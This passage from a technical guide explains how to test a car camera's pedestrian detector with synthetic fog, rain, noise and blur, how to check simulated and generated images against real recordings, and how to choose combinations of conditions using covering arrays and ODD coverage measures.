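Fog is the clearest example. In the fog calculation, the coat and the road differ by only 9 levels at a distance of 50 m and a visibility of 100 m. At 100 lux, the road's noise in clear air is 3.6 levels. Applying the fog formula to a picture that already contains this noise shrinks it to 0.8 levels. In reality, the scattered light also reaches the chip and adds its own shot noise. The road is then at level 193, or about 1,500 electrons, and its noise at the same gain is 5 levels. Adding the noise before the fog therefore makes it about a sixth of what it should be. The coat would differ from the road by 11 times the noise instead of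 less than twice, and a detector could pass a test that it should fail.

Adding a 4-pixel smear to a recorded image also halves its noise, because each new value is an average of four neighbouring ones. In a real camera, the noise arises in the chip, after the blur, so the blur doesn't reduce it. Tilting an image also smooths it slightly, because the new pixel positions fall between the old ones and the program has to average neighbouring values. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) warns users that perturbations applied one after another may not reproduce effects that occur together, and gives blur and sensor noise as an example.

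The camera processes a picture after noise has entered it, and this changes the noise's texture. Each pixel of a colour chip measures only one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads one pixel's error over several. The European Machine Vision Association's standard method of measuring camera noise (EMVA, 2021) excludes pictures processed in this way, along with denoised and sharpened ones. Denoising can also remove real detail, especially in dark areas (*ILLRAW*, 2026). Adding noise to each pixel of a finished picture independently therefore gives the detector grain that its camera would never produce, and may leave in outlines that the camera's denoising would have erased.

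For the example camera, the whole sequence is:

1. Start from a raw recording made in bright light with a short exposure, which has little noise or blur of its own. If only finished pictures exist, convert them to amounts of light first, accepting that the conversion can't undo the processing completely.
2. Add the fog, the rain's haze and its streaks, using the distances.
3. Tilt the picture and its labels.
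4. Add drops on the glass, defocus and vibration blur.
5. Convert to electrons at the chosen illuminance, draw the shot noise, add the read noise, apply the gain, and round to whole numbers within the chip's limits.
6. Run the camera's own processing, and compress the result as the car does.

The last step is the most likely to be missing, because camera suppliers often keep their processing secret. A team without those details could photograph a test chart in a dim hall and check that the noise in its simulated pictures is similar in strength and grain to the noise in the photograph.

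### NRTK as a working catalogue

Testers can use the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which includes the haze tool mentioned earlier, instead of programming all of this themselves. According to NRTK (2026), the toolkit reached a stable version 1.0 in April 2026, and the US Defense Department's digital and AI office paid for part of the work. Its most useful page for planning is *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, which matches problems that arise in use with functions that simulate them.

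| Operational risk | NRTK's perturbation | Main parameters | Use for the car camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme illumination | Brightness | Factor | Poor stand-in for night, since the factor isn't in lux |
| High-frequency vibration | Jitter | Jitter in x and y | Vibration blur |
| Target out of focus | Defocus | Spot radius in x and y | Lens moved by heat or a knock |
| Sensor noise | pyBSM sensor model | Read noise, dark current, exposure | Night, with measured values |
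| Mist, fog or snow | Haze | Factor, depth map | Visibility, if the user supplies depth |
| Water on the lens | Water droplets | Number and size of drops | Rain on the glass |
| Radial distortion | Radial distortion | Distortion coefficients | Differences between lenses |
| Turbulence | Turbulence | Altitude, aperture, exposure | Little, over 50 m |

The blur and sensor functions rely on pyBSM, which models the whole path from scene to electronics and began at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. LeMaster and Eismann (2017), in *pyBSM*, already used it to evaluate a program that detects objects in images. Its advantage over ordinary image filters is that its settings are properties of hardware. RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, give the example of finding how much shaking a detector tolerates before a drone needs a stabilised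 mount.

The model was originally made for aerial images. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* describes a reference picture by a single number of metres per pixel, which works for ground seen from an aircraft but less well for objects at different distances. In the example camera's picture, a pixel covers 6 mm at 10 m and 30 mm at 50 m. pyBSM also assumes the same blur across the whole field of view, whereas wide-angle lenses are usually softer towards the edges.

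A setting expressed in physical units can still be unrealistic. NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* illustrates "light" read noise with 500,000 electrons and "heavy" with 10 million. The real chip that pyBSM uses as an example has a read noise of 1 to 3.7 electrons, and NRTK's simulated pixel can hold only 100,000 electrons by default. Someone evidently chose these settings to make the effect visible in a sample picture. A detector's score at "light" noise therefore doesn't correspond to any level of illumination, and a tester should enter measured values instead.

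NRTK lists several risks for which it has no perturbation, including a viewing angle that differs from the training pictures, shadows, dirt on the lens, a camera's switch to night mode, and compression errors. Glare has no entry of its own either, though RichardWebster and Veenhuis list a lens-flare effect that NRTK borrows from another program. For the viewing angle, NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* offer only flat rotation, scaling and shifting of the picture. These are enough for the example's one degree of pitch near the horizon, but larger tilts need H, and a different mounting position needs depth.

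As of February 2026, NRTK was still comparing its perturbations with real degraded images. It recommends the perturbations for early screening and comparing models, and advises against using them for certification or precise predictions of performance on the road.

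## Using simulators and generative models, and checking the result against reality

Some operating conditions, such as fog around street lamps at night, are too complicated to reproduce with a formula. Testers can instead build the scene in a simulator, which draws pictures from a three-dimensional model. They can also use a generative model, a neural network trained on many pictures to produce new ones.

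| Method | What the tester sets | Labels | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to a recording | A physical quantity, such as visibility in metres | Stay valid or move by a known rule | Wrong distances, and effects that the formula leaves out |
| Rendered simulation | Everything in the scene, though often on the simulator's own scales | Exact, because the program placed every object | Artificial surfaces, simplified weather, missing camera faults |
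| Generative model | Usually a text description or example pictures | Uncertain, because the model can add, move or erase objects | Invented details, and no fixed link between the setting and a physical quantity |

Some programs combine these methods. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula approach to wet roads with a program called CascadeRS. One neural network estimates depth and another marks the pixels that show the ground. The program mirrors the scene onto the ground, blurs the reflection to imitate wet asphalt, adds puddles with random outlines, and then adds fog and ten layers of rain streaks. It needs no rainy pictures for training. However, the user sets the rain intensity on the program's own scale, not in millimetres per hour.

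### Rendered simulation

A simulator can repeat a scene as well as supply exact labels and distances. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes how to log the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians during a clear-weather drive in CARLA, the simulator used for FogDrive, and then replay the drive in fog, rain and at night. The resulting images show the same objects in the same positions, which is practically impossible to arrange on a real street.

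Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, used CARLA to find out which conditions most impair perception (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The team set cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's direction and height to three levels each, and combined them with four degrees of occlusion (how much of the sign another object hid), giving 3^5 × 4 = 972 scenarios. They then averaged five detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

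Fog density and the sun's height had the largest effects of the five weather settings. Confidence fell as fog rose from 0 to 67%, regardless of occlusion, and the results were least consistent in thick fog at night. Occlusion could also cause a failure in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 m. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m and then fell to 0.55 over the next three metres. A braking system that relied on each frame separately might start to brake and then stop braking.

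The average confidence is a better warning of failure than disagreement between the detectors. Vassilev and colleagues used disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty, but they also found cases where all five detectors missed the sign and so agreed.

These results are more useful for ranking the conditions than for finding the limit at which the system fails. CARLA's fog setting is a percentage, so a failure at 67% can't be converted into metres of visibility without a further measurement. The team also used the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario, which made the rainy ones too easy to pass, because its formula gives a longer distance of about 51 m on wet asphalt.

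Vassilev and colleagues point out that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified, and that its cameras show almost no motion blur at speed. All five detectors were trained on ordinary photographs, so the artificial look could also have lowered their confidence. The clear-weather baseline makes this less of a concern, because the average there passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance.

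Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 miles per hour, confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, and then recovered. At 25 miles per hour, confidence stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. They take this as confirmation that the simulated findings reflect real-world robustness, but the drives support that for occlusion at most, since they report no fog on either drive.

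For the car camera, a tester can avoid the percentage scale by rendering each scene in clear air and then applying the fog formula with the simulator's exact distances, as FogDrive does. The tester can then apply the blur and noise mappings in the usual order. The surfaces will still look artificial. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* passes CARLA's pictures through a generative model to make them look more real, which also improves wet roads and adds snow, a condition that CARLA doesn't offer. The labels may then no longer be exact, because the generative model may change the objects as well as their surfaces.

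### From GANs to driving world models

The earlier generative tests used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's pictures more convincing. Nobody has large numbers of photographs of the same street, with the same traffic, in both clear air and fog, so a variant called CycleGAN trains without matched photographs. It trains one generator to add fog and another to remove it, and requires a picture that goes through both to come back nearly unchanged.

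Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, used CycleGAN to test networks that steer a car from camera pictures. They trained the fog generator φ to minimise

(1 − α)·L + α·(θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|).

Here L is CycleGAN's usual error, N(x) is the steering angle for the clear picture x, θ is the smallest change in steering that the testers want to cause, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term shrinks as the foggy picture changes the steering more. The generated fog changed the steering angle by an average of almost one radian (nearly 60 degrees).

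That figure doesn't measure the effect of fog, because the training rewarded the generator for every pattern that misled the steering network, whether or not real fog contains it. The method is useful for finding failures among pictures that look foggy, but it doesn't estimate how often a car would steer wrongly on a foggy day. The test also assumes that fog doesn't change the correct steering angle, which is reasonable as long as the road is still visible.

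Most newer tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. To edit a recording, the program adds some noise to it, and the model then rebuilds the scene according to a text description. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists typical settings for Stable Diffusion XL: a transformation strength of 0.2, a guidance scale of 10, and a list of unwanted qualities such as "cartoonish". A low strength preserves more of the original scene but limits how much the weather can change. These settings don't specify the weather in physical units, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour.

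Driving world models produce whole videos, having learned from recordings how traffic scenes look and develop. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted one to change the weather in a driving video. They also had no matched pairs, so they made them from 7,000 real videos of bad weather. An image editor made the first frame of each video look clear, and another model extended that look to the remaining frames. The world model then learned to turn the artificial clear video into the real bad-weather one. It therefore learned rain and snow from real recordings, including tyre spray and the movement of windscreen wipers, which are hard to write as formulas.

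The artificial clear videos lacked some features of real ones, such as sun glare. At first, the model treated glare as a weather effect and added unnatural rain or snow. Ning and colleagues reduced the problem by gradually replacing the artificial videos with better ones that the model generated.

They also rewarded the model for leaving lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. A segmentation program, which marks the pixels belonging to each kind of object, processed the video before and after the change. The reward was the area where the two sets of marked pixels overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. This training raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.69. At 0.69, almost a third of the combined area is still unmatched, though part of that may come from the segmentation program missing objects in bad weather. Because of such misses, Ning and colleagues consider these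 scores unreliable for comparing clear and bad weather, so they computed the reward during training without asking the model to change the weather.

A model can also score well on preservation by changing very little. In the RealWeather comparison, the general video editor Wan2.1-VACE changed the structure of the scenes least, with a distance of 0.01 against RealWeather's 0.04. But it added hardly any weather, so it also had the lowest realism score, 2.24 against RealWeather's 4.99. RealWeather is a promising way to produce tests, but in the main experiments only the videos were assessed, and no driving system was run on them. The experiments therefore haven't yet shown that a system responds to RealWeather's rain as it would to real rain.

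### Checking units and labels

*Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) calls a sensor reading conforming if some arrangement of the real world could have produced it. If a system fails on a reading that doesn't conform, the failure is probably a false alarm. Nobody can check every picture for conformance, but a tester can check a mapping in four ways, starting with the easiest: its units, its labels, how real its results look to people, and whether the system responds to those results as it does to the real condition.

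A simulator's fog percentage can be converted into visibility with a simple measurement. The tester places a black board at distance d, with nothing but fog behind it, and measures the share c of its contrast that remains. The fog formula then gives

V = 3d / ln(1/c).

If a board 50 m away keeps 40% of its contrast, the visibility is about 164 m. At that visibility, a board at 25 m should keep about 63% and one at 100 m about 16%. If they don't, the simulator's fog doesn't reduce contrast with distance the way real fog does, and no single visibility describes it. This check, like the formula, requires pixel values that are proportional to light.

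Each generated picture needs this measurement, because the same request for "dense fog" can produce different densities in different scenes. If the original recording includes lidar distances, the tester can use dark objects in the scene in place of the board and assign each picture to the visibility level it actually shows.

Where no such formula exists, as for snow, a comparison with real photographs can at least exclude extreme settings. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, measures two visual features for rain and two for snow. On each feature, every synthetic severity level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values in real bad-weather photographs. *CrowdCC* states in its appendix that this check doesn't establish whether models would rank the same way in natural weather as in synthetic weather.

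Labels need a separate check, because a generative model can erase a labeled pedestrian and still produce a realistic street. Suppose it erases one pedestrian in 100, and the detector misses 2% of the others. The measured miss rate is then about 3%, and the generator causes about a third of those misses. An automatic check has trouble distinguishing pedestrians the model has deleted from those hidden by fog, since both disappear from the segmentation. A person comparing the generated image with the clear recording can often tell them apart, so the team should at least review a sample of the misses by hand.

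Some models avoid part of the problem by generating video from the labels. *InstaDrive* (2026) generates driving video from the labelled object positions in nuScenes, then runs a previously trained detector on the result. If the detector finds the objects where the labels place them, the labels probably still match the video. The check is circular when the same detector is the system under test, because a low score could come from bad images or a weak detector. A tester can make the cause clearer by generating a clear-weather version first. If the detector does as well on that version as on real clear-weather recordings, a drop on the foggy version is more likely to come from the fog.

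Woodlief and colleagues create test pictures by changing a photograph and its label together. Their program takes a car or a pedestrian from one labelled photograph, inserts it into another, and adds it to that photograph's label. Each change has conditions that prevent implausible results, such as one car overlapping another. They used the method to produce 150,000 test pictures for five perception systems. They cite an average labelling time of more than 90 minutes per picture for one driving dataset, so labelling this many by hand would have been impractical.

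### Realistic to people, different for a network

Mohamed and Huang tested the realism of Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog to camera and lidar recordings, by showing 22 people 20 pairs of foggy pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same clear photograph and had the same visibility, between 20 and 80 m. One was made by Clear2Fog and the other came from an older dataset called Multifog KITTI. Across 440 judgements, people chose Clear2Fog's picture as the more realistic one 92.95% of the time, and they largely agreed with each other. Both pictures were synthetic, so the study doesn't show that people would mistake Clear2Fog's fog for real fog.

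This preference did not carry over to detectors. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on clear recordings and others on the same recordings with synthetic fog added, then ran them all on 1,140 photographs of real fog. Training on synthetic fog did not help, though it should have if synthetic fog were equivalent to real fog. The clear-weather detector scored 0.065 in mean average precision, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on fog of 150 m visibility and 0.059 for the one trained on mixed fog. All these scores are very low, presumably because the real photographs also came from a different region and a different camera, so they are weak evidence about the fog itself.

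Next, they fine-tuned the fog detectors (continued training them) on some of the real foggy photographs and compared them with a detector that had never been trained on synthetic fog. They did this at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and at ten times that rate.

| Training before the real fog | Score at the standard rate | Score at ten times the rate |
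|---|---|---|
| No synthetic fog | 0.2553 | not reported |
| Clear2Fog, 150 m visibility | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Clear2Fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |

At the standard learning rate, synthetic fog made the final detector slightly worse, an effect known as negative transfer. At the higher rate, all three versions did slightly better than the detector without synthetic fog, and the dataset that people had found less realistic gave the best result. Part of that gain could come from the learning rate rather than the fog.

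Synthetic fog doesn't always cause negative transfer. In a separate experiment based on the KITTI driving recordings, it raised the average score, to 0.2720 with Clear2Fog's mixed fog. The results come from a test set of only about 170 photographs, and the comparison at the standard rate has no detector trained on the same driving recordings without fog, so it can't separate the effect of artificial fog from the effect of an unfamiliar region. The experiments do establish that the images people strongly preferred gave the detector no measurable advantage. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge the overall colour and consistency of a scene, while detectors depend on the features that distinguish objects.

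Tijink and colleagues found a similar mismatch for rain. They had 77 people rate rainy pictures from four programs. CascadeRS received one of the top two grades in 61% of ratings and TPSeNCE, a GAN, in 60%, though CascadeRS clearly won when people ranked the pictures side by side. TPSeNCE's ratings benefited because the team had first discarded its pictures with puddles in impossible places. But when the team ran three segmentation networks on the rainy pictures, the networks scored close to their clear-weather results on TPSeNCE's rain, whereas real rain lowered their scores. A network could therefore pass a test with TPSeNCE's convincing rain and still do badly in real rain.

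Some simulated rain was instead too harsh. The physics-based streaks that Tremblay and colleagues' work builds on lowered scores far below those in real rain. CascadeRS came close to real rain for one network, SegFormer, but was too harsh for the other two, especially at high intensities. So a mapping's realism can depend on the network being tested. The comparison is only approximate, because the real-rain pictures, from the public dataset ACDC, show different streets, and many have drops on the lens, which CascadeRS doesn't simulate. Adding the effects one at a time showed that reflections on the road lowered scores more than streaks alone. This supports the earlier suspicion that wet roads explain part of the effect of real rain that streaks and haze don't capture.

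Automatic realism scores cannot replace a human study, let alone real recordings. Tijink and colleagues also had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash rank the pictures. It ranked a program called Cityscapes-Rain first and TPSeNCE joint last, while people ranked TPSeNCE second. Another common score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the averages and spreads of features that a neural network extracts from two collections of pictures. CascadeRS scored closest to one collection of real rain pictures, and TPSeNCE scored closest to another. *DriveCtrl* (2026), a method for making simulated driving videos look real, avoids FID because even two sets of real videos from the same dataset can be far apart. FID depends on what the scenes contain as well as on how real they look.

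The most direct check compares the same scene in real and synthetic versions of the same condition. For the car camera, a team could mount the camera beside a road next to a visibility meter, put a dummy 50 m away, and record in clear air and on several foggy days. It would then apply the fog mapping to the clear recording at each measured visibility and compare the detector's scores in real and computed fog. If the confidence for the dummy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in real fog but only to 0.8 in computed fog, the computed fog is too easy for the detector, even if it looks realistic. Pais and colleagues' comparison of real and computed darkness is close to this design, but its two sets of pictures showed different people.

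### Severity levels without units

Many tests don't use physical parameters. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark has five severity levels for each type of corruption. Each level is a preset in the program, such as a certain blur width or noise strength, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur aren't measured on a common scale.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, tried to make such levels comparable in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They sorted 59 degradation programs by cause and by visible effect, such as noise or blur. The cause is the stage at which the problem arises: the environment, the sensor and its optics, the camera's processing, or the transfer of data.

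Choosing a repair requires knowing what degraded the image. A pedestrian may look blurred because the lens is out of focus, the mount is shaking or the denoising is excessive, and each problem has a different remedy. Test scores alone may not reveal the cause. In *CrowdCC*, the tested models ranked in almost the same order under lens flare as under depth-based haze (a rank correlation of 0.944), but a lens hood would help only against flare.

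To measure how strong each level is, Becker and colleagues compared clean and degraded versions of the same pictures in three ways.

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average squared change in pixel value. It is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. It is 1 for identical pictures.
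- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a trained network and measures how much its internal responses differ, with weights chosen to match human judgement. It is 0 for identical pictures.

Two of the 59 programs have the name "Gaussian blur". One comes from ImageNet-C, and the other from a collection made for research on how people perceive image quality. Their levels have little to do with each other:

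| Level | PSNR, ImageNet-C | PSNR, image-quality version | LPIPS, ImageNet-C | LPIPS, image-quality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 dB | 50.0 dB (no change) | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 dB | 35.6 dB | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 dB | 27.4 dB | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 dB | 24.2 dB | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 dB | 21.3 dB | 0.544 | 0.491 |

Level 3 blur in the image-quality version is about as strong as level 1 blur in ImageNet-C. A supplier who reports that a detector "withstands Gaussian blur up to level 3" could therefore mean either of two very different strengths of blur. The SSIM values conflict with the other two measures here and make ImageNet-C's blur look far weaker. The most likely explanation is that the SSIM figures for the two collections are on different scales, so a tester should compute all the values with one program.

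The measurements also showed that a higher severity level doesn't always mean a stronger distortion. In ImageNet-C, elastic transform is much weaker at level 3 (PSNR 18.7 dB) than at level 2 (12.8 dB). Fog's PSNR barely changes between level 1 (13.9 dB) and level 5 (11.8 dB), although its LPIPS roughly doubles. In the image-quality collection, five of the 24 programs produced no measurable change in PSNR at any level, so a detector tested with those five would appear perfectly robust. Comparing a few images before and after the change would quickly reveal this problem.

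None of the three measures predicts how hard detection becomes, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Brightening the example camera's whole image by 50 levels gives a PSNR of about 14 dB, a large change by this measure, but the pedestrian is still easy to see as long as the bright areas don't saturate. A pedestrian at 50 m covers only about 1,000 of the image's 2 million pixels. If painting over the pedestrian changes those pixels by 50 levels, the PSNR is about 47 dB, which counts as almost no change. The measures work well for comparing two versions of the same effect, such as the two blurs, but poorly for comparing different effects, such as fog and noise. If an effect has a physical unit, the tester should measure it in that unit.

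### Does synthetic robustness predict real robustness?

In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. They counted a classifier as robust only if it did better on the changed pictures than its accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict.

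More recent work on driving scenes is more encouraging. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between networks' average scores on synthetic corruptions and on ACDC's real images of bad weather and darkness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same for ImageNet-C's corruption types at severity level 3, and for snow separately. Both studies rely on ACDC, so they are hardly independent.

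The two answers are compatible, because scores can correlate without any transfer of robustness. Suppose three networks score 60, 70 and 80 in clear weather. They score 40, 50 and 60 in synthetic fog, a loss of 20 points each, and 30, 40 and 50 in real fog, a loss of 30. The synthetic and real fog scores correlate perfectly, but only because the better networks are better in every condition. The synthetic test also understates the loss by ten points. A fourth network, trained on synthetic fog, might score 70 in clear weather, 65 in synthetic fog and 40 in real fog. It would rank first in synthetic fog but tie for second in real fog.

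*SemSegBench & DetecBench* goes too far in concluding that there is no need to collect pictures of such conditions. A strong correlation supports using synthetic corruptions to choose between ordinary networks, but it doesn't show how well the chosen network will do in real fog. The correlation is also least trustworthy for networks trained on similar synthetic changes, which is now a common way to make them robust.

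### What a synthetic result may be used to claim

A failure on synthetic data is a reason to look for the same failure on real data. A pass is less trustworthy than a failure, because many of the mistakes described so far, such as adding noise before fog, make the test too easy.

A sensible rule is to claim no more about the real condition than the comparison with real recordings supports. Without that comparison, the team can report only how the detector behaves on synthetic images, which is enough to find weak spots and decide what to record next. If several detectors have ranked in the same order on synthetic and real data, the team can use synthetic data to choose between similar detectors. To state a limit in physical units, such as "works down to 200 m visibility", the team needs a mapping from the synthetic settings to those units, labels that are still correct in the synthetic images,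 and agreement between the detector's results on synthetic images and on real recordings at that visibility.

Suppose the car camera's detector misses 3% of pedestrians in computed fog at 200 m visibility and 5% in matching real fog. The team should report the 5% and expect its other computed results at 200 m to be too optimistic. If the team has no real recordings at 100 m visibility, it can't assume the gap is still two percentage points, since errors in distance and fog brightness matter more as contrast shrinks. Because the same synthetic rain can be realistic for one network and too harsh for another, the team has to repeat the comparison whenever it replaces or retrains the detector.

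## Choosing which combinations of conditions to test

Once each parameter has a mapping, a team can compute test images for any of the 15,625 cells. The plan that takes the least work is to change one condition at a time and leave the others at their easiest level. For the car camera, this takes 25 tests (one with every parameter at its easiest level and four more for each of the six parameters), but it would miss the most dangerous case.

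On a foggy night, a pedestrian's dark coat 50 m away differs from the road by 9 grey levels, while the noise is at least 14, so the outline is hidden by the noise. The outline stays visible in daytime fog, where the noise is below 2 levels, and on a clear night, where the difference is 40. A detector might still find the pedestrian on a foggy night by averaging over many pixels, but separate tests of fog and darkness can't show whether it does.

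*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple check for whether two conditions interact. If they act independently, the share of correct answers under both should be the product of the two separate shares. A network that is right 90% of the time in fog and 80% of the time in the dark should be right about 72% of the time in both. If it is right only 40% of the time, the conditions interact. As stated, the rule works only for a network that is almost perfect on unaltered images. One tested network, an object detector for driving scenes, scored 82.2% on unaltered images. Two harmless changes would leave its score at 82.2%, but the product would be 68%. Dividing the product by the score on unaltered images corrects this.

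### All pairs in 25 tests

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any t parameters occurs at least once. Testers call this t-way coverage. Three parameters with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Visibility | Light | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Dry |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Rain |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Rain |
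| 4 | Fog | Night | Dry |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. But no test combines fog, night and rain, so the array would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

The saving in tests grows with the number of parameters. For the car camera, 25 tests cover all pairs and 125 cover all triples, compared with 15,625 for the full grid. At one test an hour on a test track, the pairs would take about three working days, the triples 16 working days and the full grid almost eight years of work.

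To build the 25-test array, number each parameter's levels from 0 to 4 in the order of the camera's table. Let a and b each run from 0 to 4, and set the six parameters to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

subtracting 5 from any result until it is below 5. Any two of these six values determine a and b, so each pair of levels occurs in exactly one test. A similar formula with three numbers produces the 125-test array. (The sizes come out this small because five is a prime number and there are only six parameters. A seventh would need more than 25 tests.)

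Covering each pair only once is a weakness. The single test with 100 m visibility and 10 lux has a = 4 and b = 4, which puts the pedestrian at the first distance level, 10 m. At that distance the coat and the road still differ by about 30 grey levels, and the pedestrian is five times as tall in the image as at 50 m. The detector could easily pass, and the team would mark "fog at night" as tested without having tried the more important case of a pedestrian farther away. That case depends on three parameters (visibility, light and distance), so the camera tests need at least three-way coverage.

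Deleting an unrealistic test can also remove realistic pairs of conditions that no other test covers. With a = 4 and b = 0, the formula gives the thickest fog, full sun, the heaviest rain and 4 pixels of vibration blur. This combination is unrealistic, but it is the only test in the array with both the thickest fog and a pedestrian 50 m away, so deleting it leaves that pair untested. The team has to give its rules about impossible combinations to the program that builds the array, so that the program can cover the remaining pairs in other tests.

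Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, ran into the same difficulty with "k-projection coverage", which measures how many combinations of k labels a data set contains. A tool can use this measure to suggest the most valuable missing images, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. They advise filtering the suggestions by how likely the scene is and how hard it would be to photograph.

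### Do only a few parameters interact?

Covering arrays depend on the assumption that most failures involve only a few parameters. This is plausible for conventional software, where a fault often lies in code that runs only when two or three settings have particular values. Any test with those values will expose the fault, whatever the other settings are.

Slightly thick fog, slightly dim light, light rain and a little blur may each be harmless alone but together make an image unreadable. When Arif and colleagues tested five networks on every combination of up to four changes, scores fell further and varied more with each added change. There was no obvious number of conditions at which a tester could safely stop.

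A neural network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the conditions. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a failed test of such a network isn't a bug that can simply be fixed, because occasional errors are always to be expected. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians even in good conditions, a 125-test array with one image per test will produce about two or three misses unrelated to the combinations. Each test therefore needs a set of images rather than a single one.

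Covering arrays are a good way to spread a small number of expensive tests across combinations of conditions, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the untested combinations are safe.

### Complete coverage

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA expects an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which most naturally means two-way coverage. It also expects the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but doesn't define that level. Edge cases, such as snow and fog for a camera, need their own tests, as do conditions outside the ODD.

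Collecting more recordings doesn't fill the gaps by itself. For *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues recorded 100 five-minute runs in the CARLA simulator with random maps, weather, times of day and traffic. They analysed each run from the viewpoint of every car in it, which gave 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments. These covered only 26% of the possible classes of driving situation. In a coarser classification, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments. The 1,104 hours overstate the variety because they come from just over eight hours of simulated traffic, but real traffic also repeats common situations far more often than rare ones.

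The full list of missing classes had 3,702 entries, too many to work through. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five. One was a yield sign in heavy traffic, missing because the maps' only yield sign was on a small side road. A team with a large archive of camera recordings could run the same check in an afternoon and find, for instance, that it has no recordings of fog below 100 lux.

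*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), also from the German Aerospace Center, turns EASA's wording into a five-step procedure.

1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. Then split the groups again temporarily, to check that the grouping hides no dangerous difference.
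2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependency follows from physics or only shows up as a tendency in the data.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or can't be dangerous. Keep every doubtful one. Removing combinations merely because they are rare requires the authority's consent.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into ranges, with narrower ranges where small differences matter more for safety.
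5. Count how many of the remaining cells contain at least one test, and divide by the number of remaining cells. The ratio r has to reach 1. Until it does, turn the list of empty cells into new tests and repeat the count.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude (100 ranges), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 ranges each), the seconds left until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (9). Together these give 55,296,000 cells. In the scenarios used, the other aircraft always flew level, so its vertical speed needed only one range. They also reduced the previous advice to one range, because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. These two changes left 192,000 cells.

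Physics then removed more. An aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and the system has to prevent the two from coming within 100 feet of each other vertically. With τ seconds left, a near-collision is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

100 + 53.3τ feet.

At 10 seconds the limit is 633 feet, so the rule removes cells with larger differences. After about 26 seconds the limit exceeds 1,500 feet, the edge of the domain, and the rule removes nothing. A second rule removed all cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart. Together, the two rules left 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer than before.

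The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. This is unsurprising, since the scenarios were not designed for coverage, but it illustrates that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage.

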